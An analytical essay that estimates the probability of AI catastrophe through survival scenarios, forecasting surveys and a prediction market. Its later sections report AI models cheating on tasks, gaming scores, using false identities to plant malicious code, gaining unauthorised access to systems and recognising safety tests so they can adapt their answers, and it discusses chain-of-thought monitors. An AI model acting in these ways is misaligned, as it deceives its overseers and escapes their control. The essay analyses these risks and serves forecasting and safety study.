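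Cappelen and colleagues say early in their paper that the challenges to each survival scenario are structurally independent, but they later acknowledge some overlap between the challenges to alignment and to oversight. If humans and AIs compete for resources and control, for instance, AIs are more likely to have hostile goals and are also harder to supervise. A forecaster therefore can't judge oversight by how well it works on today's mostly cooperative systems.

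Dependence between layers can also lower the risk. A serious accident caused by badly aligned AI might frighten governments into a ban before anything worse happens. Some experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey expected such warning events to bring protective measures before AI killed 10% of humanity. On this view, badly aligned AI makes a ban more likely, so the lack of a ban would be slight evidence that AI is well aligned.

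Because an accident might lead to a ban, early success at oversight can increase the later risk by preventing that accident. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Since no disaster happens, nobody intervenes, and by 2040 developers have built a system that can bypass the technology and destroy humanity.

### The average can be much higher than the typical case

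People are usually also unsure of their inputs. A forecaster might think that each of the four layers is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of working. If the doubts about the different layers are unrelated, there are 16 equally likely combinations.

| Unreliable layers (10% chance of working) | Number of combinations | P(doom) in each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01% |
| One | 4 | 0.09% |
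| Two | 6 | 0.81% |
| Three | 4 | 7.29% |
| Four | 1 | 65.61% |

The risk is below 1% in 11 of the 16 combinations, and the median is 0.81%. The mean is 6.25%, and about two-thirds of it comes from the worst combination. The forecaster's probability of doom is the mean, because an event's overall probability is the average of its probability in each case, weighted by how likely each case is. Reporting the median would leave out nearly all of the risk, even though the forecaster could truthfully say that the risk is probably under 1%.

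The gap grows if the forecaster's doubts about the layers are related. Suppose the forecaster gives the strong optimist a 50% chance of being right about every layer and the pessimist the other 50%. Then P(doom) is halfway between 0.01% and 65.61%, or 32.8%. Averaging the two people's inputs first gives a 50% chance of failure for every layer and a P(doom) of 6.25%, because this method leaves out the possibility that all four layers are unreliable together.

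By the same arithmetic, someone who leans heavily towards the strong optimist's view must give the pessimist's view less than about a 1.5% chance to keep their own estimate below 1%. Such a low probability may be reasonable if they have good grounds for thinking the pessimist badly wrong. But a low estimate of risk requires confidence in the model behind it as well as favourable numbers within the model.

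Surveys are different because the variation is between people. The median is the middle respondent's answer, and a few very high answers hardly affect it. It therefore describes a typical respondent well, but it may differ from the estimate someone would reach by giving some weight to every respondent's view.

### A tree with three branches and published figures

Another way to divide the future is by the pace of AI progress. The earlier calculation of the risk that AI kills more than 10% of humanity, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, amounts to a tree with three branches.

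| Progress to 2030 | Weight | Risk by 2100 | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 28% | 2% | 0.56% |
| In between | 49% | 2% to 10% | 0.98% to 4.9% |
| Rapid | 23% | 10% | 2.3% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **3.84% to 7.76%** |

If the middle case carries a risk of 6%, halfway between the other two, the total is 5.8%. For comparison, Hadshar describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants estimated the risk of a catastrophe on the same scale by 2100, without assuming any particular pace of progress. Superforecasters put it at 2.13% and domain experts at 12%, one below the range and the other above it.

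The weights are the weakest part of the calculation. In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for the progress made. The institute can check these predictions later, but a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 51% sure. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities. After critics objected, it corrected *Introducing LEAP*, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow.

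The predicted vote share could be much higher than the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose an expert thinks 85% of the panel would choose "rapid" after rapid progress, and 15% would choose it even after slower progress. If this expert gives rapid progress about an 11% chance, they would predict a vote share of 23%, because 0.11 × 85% + 0.89 × 15% ≈ 23%.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked directly for the probabilities of three similar scenarios. The average economist gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, which leaves 38.6% for slow progress. Even without separating moderate from rapid progress, combining these probabilities with the panel's risk figures gives a total risk between 2% and 6.9%.

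The panel's expectations have also risen since it supplied the weights. The experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06 in the spring of 2026, on a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology as important as electricity. Shifting ten percentage points of weight from slow to rapid progress would add 0.8 percentage points to the total.

Forecasters should be careful about borrowing weights from other scenarios with similar names, because these can describe different levels of AI progress. In the slow scenario that Karger and colleagues used, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, whereas in the British government's Slow Burn scenario, AI writes nearly all code by 2030.

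The 2% and 10% are also problematic because they are medians and cover an outcome far short of extinction, the death of a tenth of humanity. To estimate the risk of existential catastrophe from them, the forecaster has to add another branch for the chance that humanity never recovers. If that chance were one in five, a 5% risk of losing a tenth of humanity would mean a 1% risk of existential catastrophe, plus any risk from takeovers that kill few people.

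The calculation also works backwards from a low estimate. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and puts the total risk of such a catastrophe at 1% can put the risk at no more than 4.3% if progress is rapid, and can go that high only by assuming no risk in the other two cases.

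## Default futures in which AI never becomes dangerous enough

Many people with low estimates put most of their probability on futures in which AI never gets powerful enough to destroy humanity, or people never let it. Common examples are a technical plateau, a ban or long delay, and a world in which AI is a powerful but ordinary technology that spreads slowly and stays under human control. Each of these futures supports a low estimate only if it lasts for the whole period the estimate covers, and most published estimates run to 2100.

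### Progress stops short

The pseudonymous sceptic titotal was among those who answered Colbourn's 2023 request for survival scenarios. He thought the most likely reason for safety was that AGI "will not live up to the hype". It would do some very impressive things but make frequent mistakes, so it would be unable to take over the world.

One conceptual argument for a plateau, set out by Cappelen and colleagues, is that intelligence consists of many capacities, such as learning, reasoning and creativity, which may not add up to a single quantity. If they don't, AI could beat people at one task after another without ever becoming "superintelligent" in any clear sense. One reply, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is to imagine a mind that has ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster. Another is that danger doesn't depend on a single scale, since a system that far outdid people at hacking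 and weapons design would be dangerous even if it were bad at other tasks, such as writing novels.

The rest of the case is about current methods. A forum post, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, points out that despite years of research, AI models can't learn from video in anything like the way they learn from text. More data and computing power won't help, because a lack of them isn't the problem. Cappelen and colleagues mention similar doubts about whether larger models will learn to plan and whether there is enough human writing left to train them on. They add that such doubts may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia, and even according to the forum post, researchers will eventually solve the video problem.

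A technical barrier has to hold until the end of 2100, not just for a few decades. If there is a 10% chance in each decade that somebody finds a way past it, the chance that it lasts the 74 years from the end of 2026 is 0.9^7.4, or about 46%. A forecaster who gives a technical plateau a 68% chance, as in the even spread over four layers, has to put the chance of a breakthrough at only about 5% per decade.

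The usual objection to the plateau argument is that AI will help remove the barriers. Once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement speeds up further improvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that this process would sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates from current data that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so.

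A simple model gives a feel for this figure. Suppose one unit of progress by human researchers improves AI enough to produce *g* further units, which produce *g*² more, and so on. The total is

1 + g + g² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g),

as long as *g* is below 1. If *g* would have to be five to ten times larger to reach 1, it is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and self-improvement adds between 11% and 25% to what people would have achieved without it.

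Newer evidence suggests a stronger loop. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report on Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores rose in one year by as much as they would previously have risen in two, and that AI assistance caused 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI contributed 0.8 years' worth of progress and everything else contributed 1.2. In the simple model, 1 ÷ (1 − *g*) = 2 ÷ 1.2, so *g* is 0.4. METR stressed the uncertainty, and Anthropic, which commissioned the report, redacted the most useful evidence. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites the same report in arguing that AI will at least equal the best human experts in every field by 2030.

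Even a *g* of 0.1 speeds up progress, so AI can be far from a plateau when the loop is too weak to cause an explosion. Naam expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay and is agnostic about an explosion, thinks the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without one. Naam's argument therefore lowers the probability of a sudden takeover but gives little support to a forecast that depends on AI no longer improving.

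AI might be a threat without becoming smarter than people. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of human-level systems running large parts of the economy and the world's weapons, and coming into conflict with humans. AI companies plan to use AI workers in large numbers. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, describes OpenAI's goal of having hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months. For AI never to become dangerous enough, it may therefore have to stall below human level or cost too much to run in large numbers.

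A plateau beginning in late 2026 would also start from a high level. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Mathematicians and AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. AI has also kept improving at software work. METR measures how long a task can be, in hours of human expert effort, for AI to complete it 80% of the time. The record rose from an hour and a half on 20 April 2026 to just over three hours on 8 May.

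### When the panel expects AGI, and what could block it

The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey of the same panel helps to show how much weight a plateau can carry. The median expert, who gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, expects it by 2050 if it does, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Multiplying by the 80% gives these rough probabilities:

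| Date | Chance that AGI exists | Chance that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 80% |
| 2050 | 40% | 60% |
| 2065 | 60% | 40% |
| 2100 | 80% | 20% |

Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, with a median year of 2047. On the experts' figures, if AGI hasn't arrived by 2065, there is still an even chance that it will by 2100. The remaining 20% covers every reason AGI might not arrive by then, including a ban or a nuclear war, so the chance of a technical plateau is lower than 20%.

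The survey also included a question about what would block AGI by 2040, but the institute's summary does not report the answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panellists gave reasons for expecting slow progress, including that a bubble explains the high valuations of AI companies and the rush to build data centres. If a bubble burst, research might slow for years, but a forecaster who relies on this needs to explain why investment would not recover by 2100.

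A system could also fall short of the panel's definition of AGI for reasons other than cost. It must meet the standard in every mainly non-physical occupation, so weakness in a few would disqualify it. It must also be commercially available, so a system that a company built and kept for its own use would not count. But keeping the system in-house would not prevent a catastrophe that begins inside the company, and a system with a few weaknesses might also be dangerous.

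### Powerful but ordinary technology

The best-known account of this future is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their category of "normal" technologies includes major ones such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades while people and organisations remain in control, with more and more human work consisting of controlling AI. They think keeping that control will require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

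They argue that change will be slow because companies must turn a capability into products, people must start using the products, and organisations must then rearrange their work around them. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gave the example of steam-powered factories, whose owners at first replaced the steam engines with electric generators and gained little. They took 40 years to work out that electricity could power machines anywhere, which allowed them to lay out the factory around an assembly line. Narayanan thinks that even software engineering, which has adopted AI quickly, has barely begun the equivalent reorganisation.

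Events have supported the claim about adoption. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about risk, accepted in 2026 that AI's effects on work had been slow so far. The American economy was growing at an average rate, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a different and much weaker claim about capability. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, but they describe a world with far more advanced AI than today's and do not say that progress stops there. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* interprets Narayanan's comments as allowing a gradual path over a few decades to something very like AGI, able to replace people in much of what they do. A forecaster who accepts that path can't use slow adoption as a reason to think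 that AI will stay weak.

Slow adoption limits some dangers. For example, an AI system has fewer ways to misuse a power grid if nobody has put it in charge of one. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says there are many bottlenecks between greater capability and its effects, good and bad, and he includes existential threats among the effects people worry about. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), he and Kapoor separate misuse from the argument about jobs, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to change. The amount of harm depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

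Companies that build AI can use it without waiting for other industries to adopt it. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. That summer, OpenAI agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, though no business had adopted them. If the danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research, or from agents that escape a developer's control, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms offers little protection.

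Narayanan and Kapoor have both defended and qualified their view. Their essay gained new supporters when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they called this strange and asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one product changed their minds. In the July 2026 talk, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it. An essay from August, listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, concludes from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. If agents become able to do it, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast will lose one of its main supports.

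Critics have mostly attacked the claims about safety. Thompson argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops abilities its makers did not expect, which could justify government limits on what companies release. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such limits are burdensome and less effective than making society more resilient. *AI is not normal technology*, a forum post from May 2026, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether the essay is right. Two other sceptics, both veterans of arguments over environmental risk, reach similar conclusions from a different starting point. In the Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, they say that new risks usually turn out to look a lot like old ones, though they still think AI could do terrible damage as a tool.

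Narayanan and Kapoor call their future the median outcome but assign it no probability. Taken literally, a median leaves about half of the probability for futures in which AI has faster or larger effects, so a forecaster with a 1% estimate also needs to explain how people survive those. Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what comes after the world they describe. If AI takes 40 years to reshape work, as electricity did in factories, their account ends in about 2066, and the forecaster has to explain the remaining 34 years of the century.

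The probability tree also has no separate branch for normal technology. Normal-technology futures in which dangerous AI is impossible fall under technical plateau, and those in which people keep dangerous AI under control fall under oversight. Adding normal technology as a fifth way to survive would count the same futures twice.

### A ban or a long delay

A ban appeals to people who think dangerous AI is possible and may be hard to align. Cappelen and colleagues think it avoids the main difficulties of the other survival scenarios, because it does not depend on a scientific barrier or on AI systems behaving well. A ban might also be enforceable, because the largest models need specialised chips that are scarce and very hard to make. Governments could track those chips, limit their use or stop their production.

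Developers would still have strong reasons to continue. Suppose each of ten companies adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. A company that stops alone reduces the total from 10% to 9% and gives up all its profits from advanced AI. If all ten stopped, the risk would fall to zero, yet each might continue because it expects the others to. Governments face the same problem with each other. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) describes President Trump telling world leaders at the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". A ban would also become more expensive as the economy came to depend more on AI.

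A disaster might change these calculations by persuading people that AI is dangerous and giving governments an obvious moment to act together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Small disasters are more likely than large ones but less likely to lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues add that a ban would require AI to have clearly caused the accident and people to believe that a simple fix would not have prevented it.

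The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, but it shows how easily those conditions can fail. According to the Breakthrough Journal, reports of alarming behaviour by AI agents in 2026 led to rapid debunkings that typically blamed poor programming or bad security. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* that OpenAI paused training twice between July and late September, while governments were mostly debating, drafting and waiting. In November, legal scholars were still discussing how governments should respond, according to Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026).

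Past disasters have only sometimes led people to give up a technology. The Hindenburg fire of 1937 ended the age of passenger airships, and they have stayed abandoned for longer than the time left until 2100. But travellers could soon cross the Atlantic by aeroplane, so they lost little by giving up airships. Cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, yet governments have not banned cars or all sources of air pollution.

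### How far a restriction is from a ban

In the same mid-2026 survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to new EU powers that took effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought companies would hold back voluntarily, leaving governments less to do, and that governments usually regulate how a technology is used rather than its release.

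On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count as a restriction under the survey's rules, because the models had already been released. Calls for a slowdown followed. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, describes a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for AI companies to coordinate on slowing development. The government would exempt them from competition law and try to persuade China to do something similar. Khan objects that this would let the companies police themselves. She prefers laws with mandatory testing and independent supervision, whereas Trump promised "tremendous self-regulation".

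Members of Congress have proposed going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would let the US government block dangerous models, though none is law. The table compares these measures with what the survival scenario requires.

| Measure | What it would stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| A company pauses training | That company's training, for a while | Training by its rivals |
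| The June 2026 order | Foreign access to two models | Development, and use by Americans |
| The restriction the panel forecast | The first public release of one system in one jurisdiction | Training, internal use and release elsewhere |
| A coordinated slowdown | Fast development by companies that take part | Slower development, and development by everyone else |
| The US bills | Models the government judges dangerous | Research in other countries |
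| A lasting ban | All development of dangerous AI until at least 2100 | Research on weaker AI |

Suppose the restriction has a 50% chance of happening and, if it happens, a one in five chance of growing into an enforced worldwide ban, which would have an even chance of lasting until 2100. The probability of surviving by this route is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%. Other routes to a ban would add to this. A forecaster who cites the 50% as support for a low estimate also has to estimate the other two probabilities, and might put the one in five much higher.

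A ban that began in 2035 would need an annual risk of collapse of only about 1% to have an even chance of lasting until 2100 (0.99⁶⁵ ≈ 52%). For a 90% chance, the annual risk would have to be below 0.17%. Meanwhile, chips would probably get cheaper and methods better, so smaller groups could build what the ban forbids. A ban on AGI that allowed today's AI would also be hard to enforce because the line between them is blurred. Cappelen and colleagues consider stricter bans on all machine learning, or even on programming languages, but these would be much harder to agree on.

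A ban that ends before 2100 can still lower the risk if people use the time to learn how to align AI or supervise it. Because such a ban only delays development, the forecaster has to judge how likely alignment or oversight is to succeed after the ban ends.

### titotal's eight scenarios

titotal gave Colbourn a list of eight scenarios, which includes all three default futures in some form and several in which very powerful AI does arrive. Colbourn had asked about the risk given AGI, so some of the eight are not answers to that question.

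| titotal's scenario | Type | If the estimate assumes AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI stays too flawed to take over the world | Technical plateau | Possible only if an AGI can be that flawed |
| Monitoring and enforcement make conquest too difficult | Oversight | Still possible |
| The first AGI is not malicious and helps to defeat rogue AI | Alignment, then oversight | Still possible |
| Specialised AI works better, so people abandon general AI | Ordinary technology | Ruled out |
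| Nobody can build AGI without first solving alignment | Alignment | Still possible |
| Alignment turns out to be easy | Alignment | Still possible |
| Frequent small disasters lead to a ban on AGI | Ban | Possible only if the ban comes after the first AGI |
| There is never enough computing power for AGI | Technical plateau | Ruled out |

Colbourn objected to the first scenario because his question assumed AGI. In reply, titotal said that a digital copy of a flat-earther's mind would count as AGI but would be too mentally flawed to kill everyone. Colbourn answered that a mind with access to all the world's sensors, and thousands of years of subjective thinking time each month, might not remain a flat-earther for long. If AGI has to match skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, titotal's scenario works only if the AGI's remaining flaws are serious and lasting, or if world conquest is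 much harder than anything skilled people do. He does believe conquest would be "a ridiculously difficult task".

The eight scenarios overlap. If alignment were easy, for example, the first AGI would probably not be malicious. But sorting the scenarios by whether AGI exists in them shows which ones a forecaster would have to abandon after learning that AGI was about to arrive.

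## Default futures in which very powerful AI arrives and people survive

A forecaster who expects dangerous AI to arrive but thinks catastrophe is unlikely has to assume that its goals will be harmless or that people will be able to stop it. If the forecaster gives an 80% chance of such AI before 2100 and a 1% risk of catastrophe, they give a 79% chance to futures in which people live alongside AI that could have destroyed them.

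### What traders think a good outcome would depend on

The best record of which of these futures people think most likely is a Manifold market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?* Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, created it. Traders bet play money on which explanation will prove right if things go well. An "okay" outcome has to reach the 20% of attainable value mentioned earlier and spare people alive at the time from death or any other awful fate. Yudkowsky called the 20% threshold arbitrary and personal in *Arguably the most important topic*, a forum discussion of the market.

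The table gives the main answers in three snapshots.

| Reason for the okay outcome | Nov 2025 | Dec 2025 | Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training just works | 17% | 18% | 17% |
| Alignment is easier than Yudkowsky fears | 13% | 7% | 15% |
| AI does the alignment research | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| A new, more alignable kind of AI wins out | 7% | 5% | 9% |
| Progress is gradual enough to fix problems | 7% | 5% | 8% |
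| Something wonderful that is not on the list | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| The world delays powerful AI for long enough | 1.1% | 1.3% | 7% |
| A shorter delay and a huge effort on alignment | 9% | 6% | 5% |
| Early AI makes civilisation wiser | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| An AI's strange motivations happen to turn out well | 1.5% | 33% | 3% |
| Many competing AIs hold each other in balance | 1% | 1% | 1.3% |

The price of the "strange motivations" answer rose more than twentyfold and then fell back. One trader commented that they had raised it from 1% to 8%, reasoning that many kinds of superintelligence would come to value happiness. Another said the prices were very easy to move. According to comments from a month earlier, the answer about a new kind of AI had once reached 80%, apparently because one user believed in it strongly. The prices add up to about 100%, so a jump in one answer pushes the others down.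 The "easier than feared" answer's fall from 13% to 7% in December therefore need not mean that anyone had changed their mind about alignment. Ordinary training had the steadiest price of the leading answers.

The traders are also unusual people. A commenter in the forum discussion thought most outsiders would expect AI to be a disappointment, and guessed that traders gave this view so little weight because the market attracts people who already have strong opinions about AI risk. Another commenter regrouped an early set of prices, leaving out the answer "something else". About 49% was on answers in which alignment turns out to be easy, and 74% on answers the commenter thought relied mostly on luck.

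All the prices are conditional on an okay outcome, so they don't measure how likely one is. Someone who accepts the 17% for ordinary training puts only 1.7% on that future if they give an okay outcome a 10% chance, but about 15% if they give an okay outcome a 90% chance. The 20% threshold also excludes futures in which people live well but on a small scale, so an answer with a low price may still describe a plausible way to survive. Yudkowsky also warns traders that such a long list of answers can distort their judgement.

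### Ordinary training works

Developers train most of today's chatbots in two main stages. A model first learns to predict human writing. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of its answers, and training shifts it towards the ones they prefer. In the most popular future on the market, some version of this training produces AI that stays kind when it becomes far more capable than people. Cappelen and colleagues point out that humanity can survive without AI systems being moral saints, as long as they have no goal that gives them a reason to destroy it.

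Grace argues that training can be imperfect and still be good enough. People's values differ, so an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, on average, than leaving the future to other people. Incentives can also restrain agents with a wider range of values. Even very cruel people usually avoid doing anything terrible because it would not benefit them. Grace thinks this wider range is probably smaller for advanced AI but still exists.

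Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. An AI that cared about everything people care about except avoiding boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that leaving out an entire value is the kind of mistake a person makes when writing a list from memory, like a child who forgets the nose when drawing a face. Image models learn from a huge number of photographs and almost always include the nose.

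A model can know in great detail what people value and still pursue something else, a problem the comparison with faces doesn't address. Grace accepts that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to act on its own. Such a system's real goals could be almost anything. Cappelen and colleagues add that even successful training could lead to conflict, because companies will want AI workers that promote the company's interests, often at other people's expense. Grace's essay contains a partial answer, which is that employers tend to prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

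Recent tests show that developers have considerable control over how models behave, but that many models still behave badly. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release, gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking tasks with clear rules. All five cheated in some runs without being prompted to, at rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. More capable models did not clearly cheat more often. AISI concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, have a substantial effect.

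Other tests found much larger differences. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the security company Gray Swan measured how often models pursued a high score instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, but xAI's Grok 4.7 did so in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Cheating on a task is very different from wanting to destroy humanity, and AISI notes that it need not involve any intent to deceive. But if one badly aligned system could cause a catastrophe, safety depends on every developer. If five developers each have a 95% chance of aligning their most powerful systems, the chance that all five succeed is 77% (0.95⁵) if their failures are unrelated, and closer to 95% if they tend to succeed or fail together.

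Some misbehaviour has been more serious than cheating. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that in the summer of 2026, one of Anthropic's models used false identities during an AISI test to try to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during other tests.

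Good results in safety tests are also becoming harder to interpret. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then give the answers evaluators expect. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. This doesn't show that it behaved differently as a result. But a model that recognised 96% of tests and behaved perfectly in them could misbehave in 5% of the situations it took to be real and still misbehave in only 0.2% of tests (0.04 × 0.05). Forecasters therefore can't assume that a model will misbehave as rarely in use as it does in tests.

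### Problems appear slowly enough to fix

Alignment could be difficult and still succeed if AI's faults show up while it is too weak to do lasting harm, and developers fix each one before building something much stronger. In the market's version of this gradual scenario, which stood at 8% in March 2026, serious alignment problems never appear faster than earlier discoveries can handle them. In the similar "easier than feared" answer, alignment takes the leading developers some extra time, but less than their lead over everyone else. One trader who favoured the gradual answer suggested that AI might help slow development, because an AI with enough foresight would refuse to build a successor that would destroy everything it cared about.

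Some evidence suggests that faults can be fixed. According to a British government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers took to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Every system was still vulnerable in some way. These safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model, so strengthening them is only indirect evidence that developers can correct a model's goals.

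This future requires AI capabilities to grow predictably enough for people to prepare, but recent progress in hacking has not been that predictable. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor had succeeded in every run it finished, but months earlier OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI was testing in the summer, had failed every time. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI said that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing the most advanced systems.

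The time needed to notice and fix a problem also matters. According to Transformer, people took at least several days to detect the unwanted behaviour in each of the summer's incidents, and sometimes weeks or months. If finding and testing a fix takes eight months and a new generation of models appears every four, developers will have replaced the model twice by the time the fix is ready. The fix may carry over to the newer models, but if it doesn't, this future requires developers to hold back new models until it is ready, which brings back the competitive pressures that make a ban difficult.

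A badly aligned model might also behave well until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly. Defenders of the gradual future can answer that the first models to try this will probably be bad at it, so developers would catch some of them and learn what to look for. The summer's incidents fit this answer, since people discovered what the models had done and recovered from it. But training a model out of the bad habits developers catch could leave it with the ones they miss. A forecaster who gives this future a large probability needs a reason to think developers will catch most serious faults while they can still correct them.

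### AI systems do the alignment research

AI companies already use AI to speed up their own research, and some of that work could go into alignment. Large numbers of human-level systems would study the inner workings of other models and propose ways to align the next generation, which would then do the same for its successors. The market's answer describing this scenario, which stood at 13% in March 2026, includes the conditions that these systems can be useful without being clever enough to be deadly, and that the proposals that most impress human judges are also honest and correct.

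The second condition is harder to check. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that cheating could mislead users where it is hard to verify whether a model has done its task. It is extremely hard to verify whether a superhuman system will remain friendly once it has real power. In the same experiments, models that had cheated did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half the cases.

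Researchers can check an AI helper's work. They can hide a known flaw in a model and see whether the helper finds it, or ask a second AI to look for mistakes in the helper's proposal. Finding a mistake is often easier than producing a correct solution, so moderately trustworthy helpers could produce reliable work. These checks are weaker if the systems share the same faults, or if researchers can see the most important property only after AI has gained the power to act on its goals.

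If each generation in a chain of AI helpers has a probability *p* of aligning the next, ten generations all succeed with probability *p*¹⁰. At 99% per generation, that is only 90%, and a 99% chance of success over ten generations requires 99.9% from each. Later generations may be better at the work, however. If the first handover has a 5% chance of failure and that chance halves with each later handover, the total risk levels off at about 10%, however long the chain becomes. Bringing the total down to 1% would require a failure rate of about 0.5% at the first handover. This future therefore depends largely on how well people can align and check the first systems they trust with the job, which are probably not much stronger than today's.

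AI might also slow its own development. Cappelen and colleagues describe the legal scholar Peter Salib's argument that AI systems will not want to improve themselves, and they imagine a future in which such systems persuade humanity to ban further research. In a related answer on the market, early AIs realise that they could not align their successors, and they work honestly with humans on the problem. That answer stood at 11% in November 2025 and 1.2% in March 2026. An AI that recognised the danger would still need some influence over the companies building its successors, and a company could respond by training a more willing model.

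### Oversight catches what alignment misses

Oversight does not require AI to have good goals. Developers usually have one AI model review another's actions as it works, and often its "chain of thought", the text in which it reasons before acting. The monitor can block an action or alert a person. Cappelen and colleagues also mention lie detectors that examine a model's internal workings, and a shutdown button for any system that turns out to be dangerous.

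Monitoring AI models' written reasoning has wide support among researchers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it imperfect but promising, and asked developers to consider how their decisions might damage it. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that it works better than monitoring actions alone, and that the leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Models that wrote out more of their reasoning tended to be easier to monitor.

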